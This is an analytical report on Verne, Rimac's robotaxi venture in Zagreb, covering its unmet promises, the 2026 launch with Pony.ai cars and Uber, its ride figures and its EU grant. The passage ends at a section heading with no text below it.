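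Verne's driving in Zagreb allows a rough check on this. The company covered more than 11,700 kilometres in just over 500 hours while mapping the city, according to *Rimac's Verne Robotaxis Begin Test Drives in Zagreb* (Simmonds, 2025), an average of about 23 kilometres an hour. At this speed a car covers some 330 kilometres in 14 hours. A small electric car needs roughly 15 kWh per 100 kilometres in town, so that distance would take about 49 kWh. The remaining 11 kWh would have to run the computers, sensors, screen and heating, at an average of less than 800 watts. That may be enough in May, especially as a taxi spends part of its day waiting for customers, but in January the heater alone could use more.

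A car whose battery lasts all day has to return to the depot only once a day, and Verne designed its depot, the Mothership, around that visit. If the car is out for 14 hours, it has 10 left for charging, cleaning and inspection. Charging the battery in that time takes about 6 kilowatts, which a home charger can supply. But most cars would return at about the same time each night, so the depot needs a space for nearly every one.

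Each city was to have its own Mothership, starting with the one beside Verne's headquarters in Buzin, in southern Zagreb. Glas Slavonije reported that on 1 September 2026, two days after the grant project ended, Verne listed working "specialised infrastructure" among the goals the authorities had yet to assess.

### How Mobileye Drive was to steer the car

In February 2024 Verne announced that it would buy Mobileye Drive as the driving system for the two-seater. Mobileye's technology was already in about 170 million vehicles, mostly as driver assistance. Balkan Green Energy News' *P3, Mobileye to cooperate on autonomous vehicles* (2024) listed the parts of the system.

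The car has three kinds of sensor. Cameras read traffic lights, signs and lane markings. Radar uses radio waves to measure the distance and speed of objects, even in fog. Lidar works similarly with laser pulses and captures shapes more precisely. Mobileye treats the cameras as one system and the radar and lidar as another. Each system detects road users independently, so the car can still notice a cyclist that one of them misses. A map adds what the sensors can't see yet, and Mobileye builds it from data sent by ordinary cars fitted with its cameras. Explicit driving rules determine, for example, how much distance to keep. All of this runs on Mobileye's EyeQ chip.

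In its June 2024 announcement, Mobileye wrote that the system could cope with different places, road types, weather and local driving styles "within its operational design domains". Engineers use this term for set areas and conditions, so the phrase describes Level 4. The Italian design magazine Domus also called the car Level 4 in *Rimac to launch the Verne self-dricing robotaxi in Europe in 2026* (2024). Lider's *Rimac's Robotaxi* repeated the list of places, roads and weather but left out the limit, which makes the system sound closer to Level 5.

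In October 2026, Verne's director of operations, Filip Cindrić, explained why the company was buying a driving system. According to Mrazović, Cindrić expected all such systems to be more or less the same in the foreseeable future, so Verne would concentrate on what passengers do during the ride, such as watching films. The Recursive's *Will European Robotaxi Dream Survive Its Own Hype?* gave a simpler reason, that Rimac had more experience with cars and batteries than with machine learning. Money must have mattered too, because Waymo has spent billions of dollars on its system and Verne has raised about €150 million for all its work.

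Buying the system was the sensible choice, but if Cindrić is right, Verne's competitors can buy an equally good one, and Verne will have to win customers with comfort and price. Verne's agreement with Mobileye had been public since February 2024, so The Recursive was wrong to write that Verne announced the outsourcing in 2025. It may still be right that announcing it late damaged Verne's reputation.

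With that agreement, the companies aimed to start testing Mobileye's system on the streets of Zagreb in 2024, two years before the service was to open.

### The car that did not come

Verne unveiled the two-seater on 26 June 2024 at the Rimac Campus in Kerestinec, west of Zagreb. Prime Minister Andrej Plenković, the transport minister and the mayor of Zagreb attended, along with investors and representatives of cities interested in the service. Plenković spoke first. Rimac then described the car and ordered one with the app on his phone.

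It did not come. "Of course this happens now. That's the presentation effect," he said, according to Miličić. He added that the team had done it many times before, or a hundred times according to both Lider and N1.

The company's explanation changed during the day. Miličić reported a mechanical error, and N1 wrote that "they" had later found a problem with the front wheel. Rimac later blamed the brakes, according to *Rimac Robotaxi to be "Cheaper Than Uber and Bolt"* (Simmonds, 2024), an English version of a Poslovni dnevnik article. "He who works also makes mistakes," he said. The three explanations may describe the same fault, because a brake that fails to release will lock a front wheel.

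Almost two years later, the editor-in-chief of The Recursive gave a less flattering account. She recalled the car standing on the stage while nothing happened. After a few uncomfortable minutes, she wrote, a man in the front row straightened up, and the whole audience could see him holding a joystick, flustered that his "toy" wouldn't start. Others then came out from behind the curtains and looked around and inside the car. Miličić, Lider, N1 and Simmonds, who all covered the event that week, don't mention the man with the joystick.

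Her account rests on one journalist's memory, but it is detailed and there is no obvious reason to doubt it. The joystick may have been ordinary equipment, since staff need some kind of remote control to move a car without a steering wheel around a workshop or onto a lorry. It may also have been there only for an emergency stop. But if the man was supposed to drive the car onto the stage with it, the call from the app was only for show, and perhaps the hundred successful attempts were too.

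A locked brake would have stopped the car whether a computer or a man with a joystick was driving it, so the breakdown is poor evidence about Mobileye's system, which may not have been working in that car. Simmonds called it a working version and wrote that testing would begin soon.

The audience could not know any of this. According to The Recursive, many people chuckled at first, but some later asked why the company had promised full autonomy when there was a man with a joystick, and why it had received so much public money. Croatians revived an old phrase, "fog seller", for someone who sells empty promises.

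### What Verne promised that day

Verne made several promises at the unveiling, and newspapers did not always report them in the same way:

- **The start:** the service would open in Zagreb in 2026.
- **Other cities:** the UK and Germany would follow in 2027, according to a press release that Verne's landlord, VGP (2024), published the next day. Most reports gave 11 cities with signed agreements, up from nine in February, but Simmonds had Pejković saying eight. Verne was negotiating with about 30 more.
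- **The price:** Lider quoted Rimac offering the best experience "for the price of a regular ride". In Simmonds' report he said it would cost less than Uber or Bolt.
- **The fleet:** Lider expected several hundred cars in Zagreb when the first rides began, and Simmonds about a hundred.
- **The factory:** a plant in Lučko, on the southwestern edge of Zagreb, would be finished in October 2025 and supply cars to the whole world.

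Everyone agreed on only one of these, the opening date. Even the larger fleet was probably smaller than the 700 cars planned in 2021. A hundred cars would not have been enough to make the business profitable, since Simmonds wrote that profitability depended on contracts with other cities.

Rimac repeated the promise of low prices in late 2025, when Carscoops reported that rides would cost less than existing services. The promise made more sense for the driverless two-seater than for a car with a paid operator.

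### A factory without a car to build

VGP, a Belgian property developer, agreed to build the factory, with a floor area of 28,500 square metres, and lease it to Verne long term. According to Croatia Week's *Croatia's first autonomous vehicle factory takes shape in Zagreb* (2025), Pejković said that the construction, the maintenance and Verne's equipment were privately funded and had nothing to do with EU funds.

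VGP expected to start building the factory in the summer of 2024. In March 2025, Simmonds reported that work had begun at the start of that year. By that month, all the columns and 95% of the roof beams were standing, and the completion date had moved from October to the end of 2025. Production was to begin in 2026 with several hundred cars, and the factory was to employ up to 400 people.

Construction of the building progressed, but there is no sign that it has produced cars for the service. Verne built its prototypes elsewhere, at a temporary plant in Sveta Nedelja. In September 2026, car production and the depot were among the goals still awaiting assessment. A month later the two-seater was still in development, so series production could not start. VGP's release didn't mention the rent, but a large factory on a long lease is expensive to leave idle.

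### Road tests in 2024 and 2025

Verne did better with its promise to test in Zagreb in 2024. In March 2025 it announced that it had been testing and demonstrating Mobileye's system in the city since June 2024, the month of the unveiling. The test cars, always with an operator, had covered about 90 square kilometres, including the city centre, Novi Zagreb and the airport. Verne had also mapped the whole city.

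This may explain why Lider wrote at the unveiling that the vehicles were already being tested around Zagreb, while Simmonds wrote that tests would start soon, first on a closed range and later on roads. Lider may have been referring to other cars with Mobileye's system, and Simmonds to the two-seater. Pejković's remarks about money also suggest that the road tests used other cars. He said in March 2025 that private investors had paid for the additional test vehicles, and in October 2026 that the grant money had gone only into the two-seater.

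At the beginning of 2025 Verne added its app and the software for staff to monitor the fleet, both developed in-house. It could now rehearse a whole ride, from order to arrival. Pejković promised more cars and much more testing that autumn, still with operators. In December the company reported continuous testing in Zagreb, but the reports don't include how many cars took part or how often the operators had to intervene.

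### What the 60 prototypes proved

Verne also had to build 60 verification prototypes as a condition for an EU payment to Croatia. These are pre-production cars for testing whether a design meets its requirements. Verne used each one to test particular parts, such as the brakes, motor, sensors or screen, and Pejković stressed that they were not for customers.

*Robotaxis to Drive on Zagreb's Roads Next Year?* (Simmonds, 2025) gives the first deadline as the first quarter of 2024. The deadline moved to 1 April 2025, and then to the date of Croatia's eighth payment request to the Commission. In March 2025 the first batch of cars was going through approval while Verne was still building others. All 60 were ready by early December, about 20 months after the first deadline.

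In late November Rimac had published a video of the prototypes. He said on Facebook that there were more than 60, at various stages of development, for uses such as crash, wind tunnel, vibration and durability tests. Carscoops called them "dozens of functional prototypes", but they were not a fleet waiting to enter service, and any used in crash tests could not carry passengers afterwards.

The Croatian Vehicle Centre (CVH) checked the prototypes. It told reporters that its task was to confirm that Verne had made them and that certain tests had taken place, though CVH had not done those tests. It did not test the driving system. Simmonds concluded that nobody outside the company knew what level of automation the cars would have.

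So the check was good evidence that Verne could build cars, but not that the cars could drive themselves. Verne's statement of September 2026 blurred this difference. The company said that the authorities had verified the delivery of all the prototypes of "fully autonomous" vehicles and that appropriate tests had taken place. Both points may be true, but a reader could easily conclude that an inspector had watched a two-seater drive itself through Zagreb.

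### About 100 cars in spring 2026

In December 2025, after the prototypes were finished, Simmonds reported that about 100 robotaxis should be on Zagreb's roads the following year. Croatia Week reported that the company planned to open the service in the spring. Pejković had given the same number of cars in 2024, but it probably came from the grant terms, which required 50 to 100 cars in the city, according to Simmonds's article.

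Neither article explicitly said the cars would be two-seaters, but readers had little reason to expect anything else, because both articles were about the two-seater's prototypes and Carscoops was still describing a car with Mobileye's system.

The company could hardly have had a hundred two-seaters ready by spring. It had taken until December to complete 60 prototypes in a temporary plant, and production in Lučko had not begun. It would also have needed permission to put a car without a steering wheel into service. People inside the company must have known most of this in December.

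Verne opened its service in April 2026, as planned, but used the Arcfox Alpha T5, a Chinese electric SUV with a steering wheel, instead of the promised two-seater. By October it had 30 of them in Zagreb, Pejković said in *Iskušali smo robotaksi* (Pavić, 2026). When the cars appeared in Uber's app in August, the Slovenian news site Siol.net noted in *Zagreb piše zgodovino, toda volan mora za zdaj ostati* that passengers were not yet riding in Verne's futuristic car.

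The change also left Mobileye's role unclear. Verne had called the collaboration a cornerstone of its plans in February 2024, and Mobileye Drive was still the system for the two-seater in late 2025. The Zagreb service now depends on Pony.ai's system. Verne could still put Mobileye's system into the two-seater, or adapt the car to Pony.ai's, which would probably require new sensors, new computers and another round of tests.

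### The two-seater in late 2026

In October 2026 Cindrić said Verne was continuously working on the two-seater, which he called the "blue bespoke" vehicle, and aimed to get it onto the roads at some point, but he gave no date. The same month Pejković told Pavić that Verne had tested its vehicle with people of all ages, "especially" the blue two-seater. This sounds like a test of how people get in, sit and use the screen, which would show little about how the car drives.

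Cindrić also said the legal basis for the car did not exist yet. In its statement from September, Verne counted new rules on autonomous driving among the project's results. The two statements may both be true, because a country can allow a computer to drive on its roads and still require every car to have a steering wheel and pedals. Cindrić said Verne's present cars must have them. At the unveiling in 2024, Plenković had promised that Croatia would "create the conditions for this concept to come to life".

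The missing rules are an obstacle, but Verne knew about them when it chose to build a car without a steering wheel. They also don't explain the whole delay. Cindrić named them as one obstacle "among other things", and the factory and the choice of driving system are both likely causes of the rest.

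## The service that opened in April 2026

Verne's own car was not ready in the spring of 2026, so the company opened its service with a Chinese car. On 26 March it announced a partnership with Pony.ai, a Chinese developer of self-driving systems, and the American ride-hailing company Uber. The first customers could book rides on 8 April.

### Who does what

The three companies set out their roles in *Verne, Pony.ai, and Uber Partner to Launch Europe’s First Commercial Robotaxi Service*. Pony.ai supplies its seventh-generation driving system, which is installed on the Arcfox Alpha T5, an electric SUV from the Chinese carmaker BAIC. Verne owns the cars, runs the service and obtains the approvals. Uber offers the rides in its app, and Verne also offers them in its own.

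Verne needed a car and a driving system that worked, and Uber also intended to invest. Uber has had no driving system of its own since it sold its self-driving unit to the American company Aurora in 2020, according to The Next Web's *Uber, Pony.ai, and Rimac’s Verne announce Europe’s first commercial robotaxi service* (2026). Pony.ai wanted a way into Europe. Roy (2026) reported in *A Croatian startup, Uber, and Pony.ai are bringing a commercial robotaxi service* that Chinese companies in this field were expanding there as they faced restrictions in the United States. Juurikas thinks Pony.ai "really needs" a partner who will obtain European approvals.

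But Verne depends on the partnership more than Pony.ai does. Verne has no other driving system in service, so the taxis in Zagreb would stop if Pony.ai withdrew. Pony.ai wrote in *Pony.ai Advances Global Deployment with Launch of Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service* (2026) that it wanted 3,000 cars in its fleet by the end of the year, and the ten or so in Zagreb would make up about 0.3% of them. It had also agreed to work in Europe with Bolt, an Estonian rival of Uber.

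The partners planned "a fleet of thousands of robotaxis over the next few years", in Zagreb and possibly other cities, but gave no opening date or number of cars for Zagreb. Juurikas noticed that they also didn't mention the two-seater, though he had heard that it was still the end goal. Verne described itself in the joint release as "building the operational layer for autonomous mobility", whereas in 2024 it had introduced itself with a car of its own. Running other companies' cars is a more modest business, and probably more realistic with Verne's funds.

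### The change from Mobileye to Pony.ai

Verne had planned for years to use Mobileye's driving system. When Verne presented the two-seater in June 2024, Johann Jungwirth, who runs Mobileye's autonomous vehicle business, said something like this would be possible "only with a system like Mobileye Drive".

Verne does not seem to have announced when it decided to switch from Mobileye's system to Pony.ai's. In a video of a ride he took on 30 March 2026, Pejković compared the ride with the situation four or five months earlier, "when we started testing here in Zagreb" (Juurikas, 2026, *Verne robotaxi service launches for PUBLIC in Zagreb with 9 robotaxis*). He almost certainly meant the cars with Pony.ai's system, because Verne had been testing Mobileye's in the city since June 2024. The Pony.ai tests would therefore have begun around November 2025, and Verne must have chosen Pony.ai before then.

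In December 2025, when the press was expecting about 100 robotaxis in Zagreb the following year, Verne was probably already testing the Chinese car it would use to launch the service. Most people learned of the car only in March 2026.

No published reason for the switch from Mobileye to Pony.ai has turned up. The Next Web's *Europe’s first commercial robotaxi service is live in Zagreb* (2026) reported that Verne had switched before the launch, but not why. The day after the partnership became public, Juurikas had only "a gut feeling" that Verne was dropping Mobileye from its own car as well, and noted that there was no official information. Pejković came closest to an explanation in the video when he said that Pony.ai had "a good system" and that its people were good partners, which was "even better", but he did not compare them with Mobileye.

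Verne probably chose Pony.ai because it could deliver a finished robotaxi in time. Pony.ai was already charging fares in China, where it had hundreds of robotaxis in Shanghai and Guangzhou, according to newmobility.news' *The robotaxi has arrived in Europe… if you live in Zagreb* (2026). Verne had intended to use Mobileye's system in the two-seater, which was still in prototype testing. Mobileye had another vehicle to offer, an electric Volkswagen van, but the Oslo service that was going to use it was still being planned in March 2026, according to a post listed on Mobileye's *Driverless MaaS* page.

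*Verne, Pony AI and Uber, A Marriage of Convenience?*, from the industry newsletter Road to Autonomy, offered a different theory. It noted that the documents for Verne's EU grant required autonomous driving technology and a mobility platform, and suggested that Verne had brought in Pony.ai for the first and Uber for the second. The dates fit quite well, since Balkan Green Energy News reported that the grant project's original deadline was 31 March 2026, five days after the partnership announcement and one day after Pejković's ride. However, Mobileye's system was also autonomous driving technology and Verne already had its own app, so the grant could explain why Verne was in a hurry but not why it changed supplier.

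### A ride in the first weeks

Verne's app was open only to people the company had accepted from a waiting list, although Pony.ai announced on 8 April that "members of the public" could now book and pay for rides. Pejković said in Claims Journal's *Europe’s First Robotaxi Service Is Underway in Croatia at $2.33 a Ride* (2026) that about 300 people had access a month later and another 4,000 were waiting. The headline of HrTurizam.hr's *Verne launches robotaxi service in Zagreb, citizens are already booking rides* (2026) therefore applied to very few citizens.

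The service ran every day from 7 in the morning to 9 in the evening. It covered about 90 square kilometres, an area roughly a seventh the size of the City of Zagreb, and included the airport. Verne's test cars with Mobileye's system had covered an area of the same size by March 2025, so the company probably used the new system on streets it already knew. Pejković told AFP in *Europe's first commercial robotaxi service rolls out in Croatia* (2026) that Verne would add each new zone only after "detailed validation".

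A ride cost €1.99 whatever the distance, even to the airport. Pejković said the low price was meant to attract users and encourage feedback, and that it would rise as the service grew. Verne banned pets and allowed at most two passengers, so for the time being the SUV carried no more people than the two-seater would have.

Reports differ on the number of cars. Juurikas counted nine at the opening, AFP and Claims Journal reported ten in early May, and DPA reported eleven in *Croatia gets Europe's first commercial robotaxi service* (2026). Verne may have added one or two during the first month.

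Pejković's video shows the car pulling up at the kerb with its doors locked and an operator in the driver's seat. A recorded voice outside the car asks the customer to unlock it with the app, and a sign on the roof thanks other people for their patience. The passenger gets into the back, fastens the seat belt and presses a start button on the touchscreen there, as *Zagreb Passengers Shower Praise on Verne Robotaxi Service* (Simmonds, 2026) also describes.

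During the ride, the screen shows the vehicles and surroundings that the car has detected. The passenger can set the air conditioning, call support or ask the car to pull over. At the end, the screen shows the view from a right-hand camera so that the passenger doesn't open the door into a passing cyclist. In the video, passengers had to get out on that side because Verne had not yet made it possible to open the left-hand door.

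### What the operator does

The operator watches the road with hands off the wheel, ready to take over if the system makes a mistake, and also reports faults. On Pejković's ride the car slowed to 40 kilometres an hour where it should have slowed only to 70, and the operator, Dario, said "Reported". Pejković told viewers that such things "take a very long time to fix". Verne deserves some credit for publishing a video that included the mistake.

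Journalists who tried the service in May had smooth rides. According to Claims Journal, the car overtook slower vehicles and steered around a manhole. On AFP's ride, the robotaxi braked hard when an oncoming car veered into the wrong lane. A recorded voice then said, "Sorry, we had to brake." The operator, Deni Link, never had to step in.

Cindrić told AFP that most rides went "without any intervention", but "most" could mean 60% or 99%, and a few good rides cannot show how often operators step in. Verne wants to remove the operators, and if they had to take over on even one ride in twenty, the system would be far from ready to drive without them.

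Cindrić also said that the cars had covered tens of thousands of kilometres with no reported collisions. That is encouraging, but an ordinary driver can easily cover as much without a crash, and operators may have prevented some collisions. He added that 90% of riders had given the service four or five stars. These riders had joined a waiting list for a robotaxi and then paid €1.99 for it, so they were probably easier to please than the average taxi customer.

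Local regulations required an operator in the car, according to Claims Journal. In April, the service also still had to meet safety and reliability standards before it could run without one, according to Verne's announcement in CE Report's *Europe’s first commercial robotaxi service launched in Zagreb*.

### Uber's app and 5,000 rides

On 19 August 2026 the same cars became available through Uber, and the companies announced that Zagreb was the first European city where people could book a self-driving car in the Uber app (Reuters, *Uber launches autonomous rides in Zagreb, its first in Europe*, 2026). The app has no separate button for robotaxis. Customers request an UberX or a Comfort, two of Uber's ordinary services, and the app offers a robotaxi if one is free (Matanović, *Zagrepčani od večeras kao prvi u Europi mogu naručiti autonomno taksi vozilo*, 2026). A licensed operator still sat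 at the wheel.

This mattered because Uber's customers did not have to get through Verne's waiting list first. In April, Verne had offered paid rides only to people it selected. If a launch means paid rides that any member of the public can book, Verne's service launched in August 2026, not April, though even in August nobody could be sure of getting a robotaxi.

Popa noted that when the service appeared on Uber, Verne spoke of "thousands of rides" without breaking the number down. According to Mrazović, the company had counted more than 5,000 rides since April by 13 October. That averages about 27 rides a day over the 188 days since the opening, or roughly two an hour during operating hours.

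The figure per car is less certain because the fleet grew. Pejković said in October that Verne had 30 cars in Zagreb, while Mrazović reported 30 as the number planned for 2027. Each car would have averaged fewer than three rides a day if ten had been in service throughout, and slightly less than one if all 30 had been. The true average must lie between those figures. A human taxi driver can do three rides in an hour or two.

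Waymo was completing about 450,000 paid rides a week in the United States in early 2026, according to The Recursive. At that rate, it would complete 5,000 rides in less than two hours.

Verne had 4,000 people on its waiting list in the spring, so a shortage of customers cannot explain its low number, at least for that period. Verne chose to let people in slowly, and it may also have used some of the cars for tests and mapping. Caution is reasonable with a new system in a new city, but after six months the service was still closer in size to a large trial than to a taxi company. AFP had reported in May that people rarely saw the cars on the street.

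### Was it the first in Europe?

Verne calls its service "Europe's first commercial robotaxi service". newmobility.news called this description accurate. It can only be judged by what "commercial" requires.

At the very least, customers have to pay. The partners themselves used the word this way in March, when they wrote that "preparations for fare-charging services" were making Zagreb the first European market for commercial robotaxis. By this standard Verne was ahead of the best-known projects elsewhere in Europe:

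| City | Company | Status |
|---|---|---|
| London | Waymo | Trials under way by March 2026; driverless service planned for the end of the year |
| London | Uber, with the British company Wayve | Trials planned for 2026; Uber had begun trials in the city by March |
| Munich | Uber, with the Chinese company Momenta | Trials planned for 2026 |
| Madrid | Uber | Self-driving cars planned for 2026 |
| Oslo | The transport company Ruter, with Mobileye's system | Service planned |

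Uber (2025) had announced its plans for London and Munich the previous November. Some of these projects may have better driving systems than Verne's, but a trial without fares does not disprove Verne's claim to be first.

In 2023 the Russian internet company Yandex began offering robotaxi rides in Moscow's Yasenevo district on terms much like Verne's in April 2026, with selected users, an employee in the car and a low fare. Moscow is in Europe, so "first in the European Union" would be a safer claim than "first in Europe".

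A stricter definition of "commercial" would require a service to be open to everyone, which Verne's was not until August. A still stricter one would require the fares to have some chance of covering the costs. Ten cars on the road for 14 hours a day need 140 hours of operators' time. Spread over 27 rides, that is more than five hours of paid work per ride, for which Verne charged €1.99. Even if only half the cars were out at any time, the fare would not come close to covering the operator's pay, let alone the car and the electricity. Pony.ai says its cars have broken even in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, meaning that each car's fares cover its own running costs, but Verne has not said this about its cars in Zagreb.

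None of this is unusual for a new service, since a company may reasonably lose money at first to attract customers. So the claim is fair if "commercial" means that people pay and "Europe" means the EU. Some reports overstated it. Hina's *Zagreb first in Europe to introduce robotaxi service, says AFP* (2026) omitted "commercial" from its headline. DPA reported that the companies running the service called it Europe's first commercial "driverless" taxi service open to the public, although the same article mentioned the person behind the wheel. According to *First driverless robotaxi in Europe* (Alvarez, 2026), Verne began carrying invited passengers without an operator only in September.

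### "Today, we did"

Pejković said on the opening day that Verne had kept its promise to launch in Zagreb in 2026. Verne made that promise when it unveiled the two-seater in June 2024, and the service matched only part of what the company had presented then.

| | Plan in June 2024 | Service in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Place and year | Zagreb, 2026 | Zagreb, 2026 |
| Price | That of a regular ride, or less than Uber | €1.99, as an introductory offer |
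| Car | Verne's two-seater | Arcfox Alpha T5 |
| Driving system | Mobileye Drive | Pony.ai's seventh generation |
| Person at the wheel | None, and no wheel | An operator |
| Cars | About 100 to several hundred | 9 to 11 |

After missing its dates in 2024 and 2025, Verne opened a service with paid rides in April 2026, within the year it had named. Its decision to run a working service on the street, where any failures would be public, rather than keep showing prototypes suggests that it cared about more than its image.

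Opening with an operator is also normal. DPA pointed out that American robotaxi services did the same in their early days. Leaving the operator out just to keep a promise would have been reckless. Verne openly mentioned the operators in its launch announcement and said that the two-seater would follow "eventually".

But the car, the driving system and the absence of a driver were most of what Verne had shown the public in 2024. The service opened with about ten Chinese SUVs and an employee at the wheel of each, and few people in Rimac's 2024 audience would have recognised it as the same project. Pejković's statement is true of the date and the paid rides, but it is misleading as a claim that Verne kept its whole promise.

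The Recursive made a similar judgment shortly before the opening. Its editor wrote that Verne had turned from a "homegrown miracle" into "a complex integration of global parts", which she thought would have been fine without the earlier hype and the public money. Her point about hype is fair, because Verne kept promising a Croatian car even after it announced in February 2024 that it would use Mobileye's driving system. When the service opened in April 2026, the car was Chinese too.

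### Can Verne stand out without its own driving system?

Verne intends to concentrate on the passenger's experience rather than develop a driving system, because Cindrić expects all driving systems to become much alike. "We want to give you back the time you have been losing in traffic," he told Mrazović.

The change of supplier partly supports this argument. Verne went from its first tests of Pony.ai's system in Zagreb to paid rides in about five months, which suggests that a robotaxi company can switch systems without starting again.

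Adapting the system for Zagreb still took a good deal of work. Pejković said parts of it had to change for Europe because, for example, cars may turn right at a red light in China and the United States but not in Croatia. Cindrić said the map had to include every sign, pedestrian crossing, cycle path and tram track in the service area. Verne would have had less reason to switch systems if the two had already been equally good and equally ready.

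When Pejković discussed the two-seater in the video, he ranked the priorities differently from Cindrić. He said safety was the basis, and the nicer interior and bigger screen were upgrades for later. That order seems right for 2026, because the faults he pointed out on his ride were an unnecessary slowdown and a door that would not open, and a bigger screen would not have made up for either.

Verne has nonetheless begun to work on the interior. By October it had removed the front passenger seat from the car Mrazović rode in, to give passengers in the back more room, and added a large screen for the route and entertainment. Pejković has also mentioned partnerships with hotels. But a competitor can copy a screen or remove a seat much faster than it can build a driving system. And according to Popa, Uber handles the passenger's experience for rides booked through its app.

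Verne's experience with local authorities may be harder to repeat elsewhere. The Next Web attributed the choice of Zagreb partly to Verne's years of talks with regulators and the city, which its ties to Rimac's companies had made easier. Rimac's name will help less with the authorities in London or Munich, where other robotaxi companies are already present.

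## The public grant and the question of repayment

In 2023 the Croatian authorities agreed to give Verne €179.5 million of EU recovery money, and they paid half of it, €89.7 million, in advance. By September 2026 the company was offering to return the whole advance if it had to.

### From €200 million to €179.5 million

On 8 July 2021, Rimac Automobili announced that the robotaxi project would receive a €200 million grant, SeeNews reported. Croatia had earmarked the sum in its recovery plan, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Croatia’s recovery and resilience plan* (2021). The plan included €6.3 billion of grants, so about 3% of the grant money was to go to one robotaxi company. The oil company INA was to get €133 million for a bioethanol project.

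The announcement was premature. Under EU state aid rules, a government needs the European Commission's approval before giving a company this much money, because a subsidy can harm competitors in other countries. Croatia formally notified the Commission of the grant in March 2023, and the Commission approved it on 25 May in decision SA.101759. By then the grant had shrunk by about a tenth, to a maximum of €179,499,215, for reasons that are unclear.

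The grant covered only research and development, not an assembly line or the cost of running taxis. The European Commission's project page, *Research, development and production of new mobility vehicles and supporting infrastructure*, describes the funded phase as "marked by the completion of the initial prototype" and the start of work on verification prototypes. Croatia intended to support the other parts of the project with regional aid, a separate subsidy for investment in less developed areas, but there is no sign that the company received any.

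The company was to do part of the research with the University of Zagreb's Faculty of Electrical Engineering and Computing, and would pay all the costs. Neither partner would patent the knowledge from the joint work, so anyone could use it. The company could protect whatever it developed alone.

### Why the Commission allowed the grant

A state may not pay a company for research it would do anyway. Croatia therefore had to show that the project would not go ahead without the grant. Lexxion quotes the Commission's reasoning at length, giving ranges where exact figures are confidential.

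Croatia's main evidence was the company's business plan. Without aid, the whole project had a net present value of minus €200 to 300 million. Net present value measures a project against the return its investors require, so this doesn't mean the company expected to lose that much cash. The plan put the project's return at about 5% a year, below its 10 to 15% cost of capital.

A €100 investment that earns 5% a year grows to €163 in ten years, a profit of €63. But to an investor who requires 12% a year, that €163 is worth only €52 today, so the investment has a net present value of minus €48. Similarly, the robotaxi project would eventually have made money on the company's own assumptions, but too little to justify the risk.

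The company had also asked several private equity and venture capital funds for money, without success. It could hardly borrow, since it had no income or track record. The Commission noted that investors appeared ready to invest only after the state had paid. That is roughly what happened. Croatia paid the advance in July 2023, and the company closed its first large investment round in February 2024.

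The Commission then checked the size of the grant. It put the costs that the grant could cover, such as staff, equipment and bought-in research, at €300 to 400 million, and the state's share of them at 45 to 50%. Together, these figures imply costs of about €359 to 399 million. The Commission's press release, reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2023), gave the share as "around 45%", which points to the top of that range. The grant was well within the usual limit for a large company doing this kind of research, which was 60%, or 70% for work with a university or with widely shared results. It was also smaller than the €200 to 300 million gap in the business plan, and Croatia told the Commission that regional aid would help to close the rest.

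The Commission also thought it "implausible" that the company would attempt a smaller or technologically less ambitious project, because the company needed the research to develop a car with Level 5 automation.

Three years later, Verne did more or less what the Commission had thought implausible. It opened a small service with finished cars and another company's Level 4 system, and Pejković says private money paid for it. The Commission may still have been right in 2023, because a young company in Zagreb might not have been able to buy a finished robotaxi then. The advance also probably helped Verne survive until it could. But there were evidently more options than a Level 5 car or nothing.

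### No public tender

Croatia chose Project 3 Mobility by name for the grant instead of setting up a scheme that other companies could enter. The European Commission's official notice of the decision, published in Polish as *Zatwierdzenie pomocy państwa zgodnie z art. 107 i 108 Traktatu* (2024), classifies the grant as "ad hoc" aid.

The objection is that without a public tender, nobody can know whether another company would have offered more or asked for less. The same company could not even rent the city's meadow near the Adriatic Bridge without a tender.

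Plenković defended the project in July 2021, saying that it fully matched the aims of the European Green Deal and was "100% digital and 100% green", SeeNews reported. Croatia later told the Commission that no similar project to develop a Level 5 electric car existed, which implies that there was no other company to invite to a tender. The Commission considered how Croatia had selected the company and concluded that the benefits of the grant outweighed any harm to competition.

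Croatia's answer explains why there were no rival bids for this project, but not why the state had to support this project in particular. If Croatia had invited offers for a robotaxi service in Zagreb without requiring a new car or Level 5, companies with a working driving system might well have applied.

### The prototype of 2021

In July 2021 Rimac said that the company had already made a robotaxi prototype and that his guests had seen it that day. SeeNews reported at the time that the project had been "under active development for the past several years".

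According to the Commission's decision, however, Croatia said the company had done only preparatory work before it applied for aid, such as developing the concept and estimating the money and staff it would need. The decision also gives the lack of a "proof of concept" as a reason the company could not get large loans.

The difference matters because the Commission can't approve aid for research that began before the company applied. Starting early shows that the company would do the work without the money.

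The public record does not reconcile the two accounts. According to the Commission's project page, the grant was supposed to pay for completing the "initial prototype", which adds to the discrepancy because Rimac had presented a prototype as finished two years before the approval.

There may be an innocent explanation if the 2021 vehicle was a rough demonstrator that shared little with the later two-seater, since research on the two-seater could then have started after the application. Much also depends on when the company applied, which must have been before Croatia notified the grant in March 2023. The earlier it applied, the less work it could have done beforehand.

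Still, the company had research staff in 2019, and the Financial Times reported in 2021 that its prototypes had been running for two years. It is hard to describe that work as only preparation. Either Rimac overstated the project's progress in 2021, or Croatia understated it when asking for the Commission's approval.

### How much money arrived

The company expected to need €450 to 550 million from 2023 to 2025 for research and all other spending. It thought investors could provide at most 60% of this, or €270 to 330 million.

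| | Plan for 2023 to 2025 | Received by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Private investors | At most €270 to 330 million | About €104 million, including money from before 2023 |
| Research grant | Up to €179.5 million | €89.7 million |
| Total | €450 to 550 million | About €194 million |

The grant and the largest possible private share would have almost exactly covered the costs at the lower end of the range. At the upper end, the company would have been about €40 million short even if everything had gone well.

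Verne received between 35% and 43% of the money it had expected to need. Private investors supplied about a third of the maximum private funding in its plan. Verne received a larger share of the public grant, half of the approved sum, only because Croatia paid that half at the start.

The company can keep an advance only if it shows that it has spent money on work the grant covers. SAFU, the Croatian agency that contracts and checks EU-funded projects, published the figures at the end of August 2026. According to Glas Slavonije's *Što se događa s Rimčevim projektom robotaksija?* (2026), SAFU had accepted costs of €17.1 million, which justified €8.77 million of the grant. The company had to pay the rest of those costs from its own funds.

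After three years the company had justified about a tenth of the advance, and almost €81 million remained unjustified. At the same rate, it would have needed accepted costs of about €175 million to justify all of it.

The €17.1 million covers only the spending that SAFU had checked and accepted. The company must have spent far more on research in that time, since it built 60 prototypes and employed a large team. SAFU did not say how much more the company had submitted or whether any of it had been rejected, so the figure could be low because the paperwork was slow, because the grant did not cover some costs, or both.

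### The profit clause

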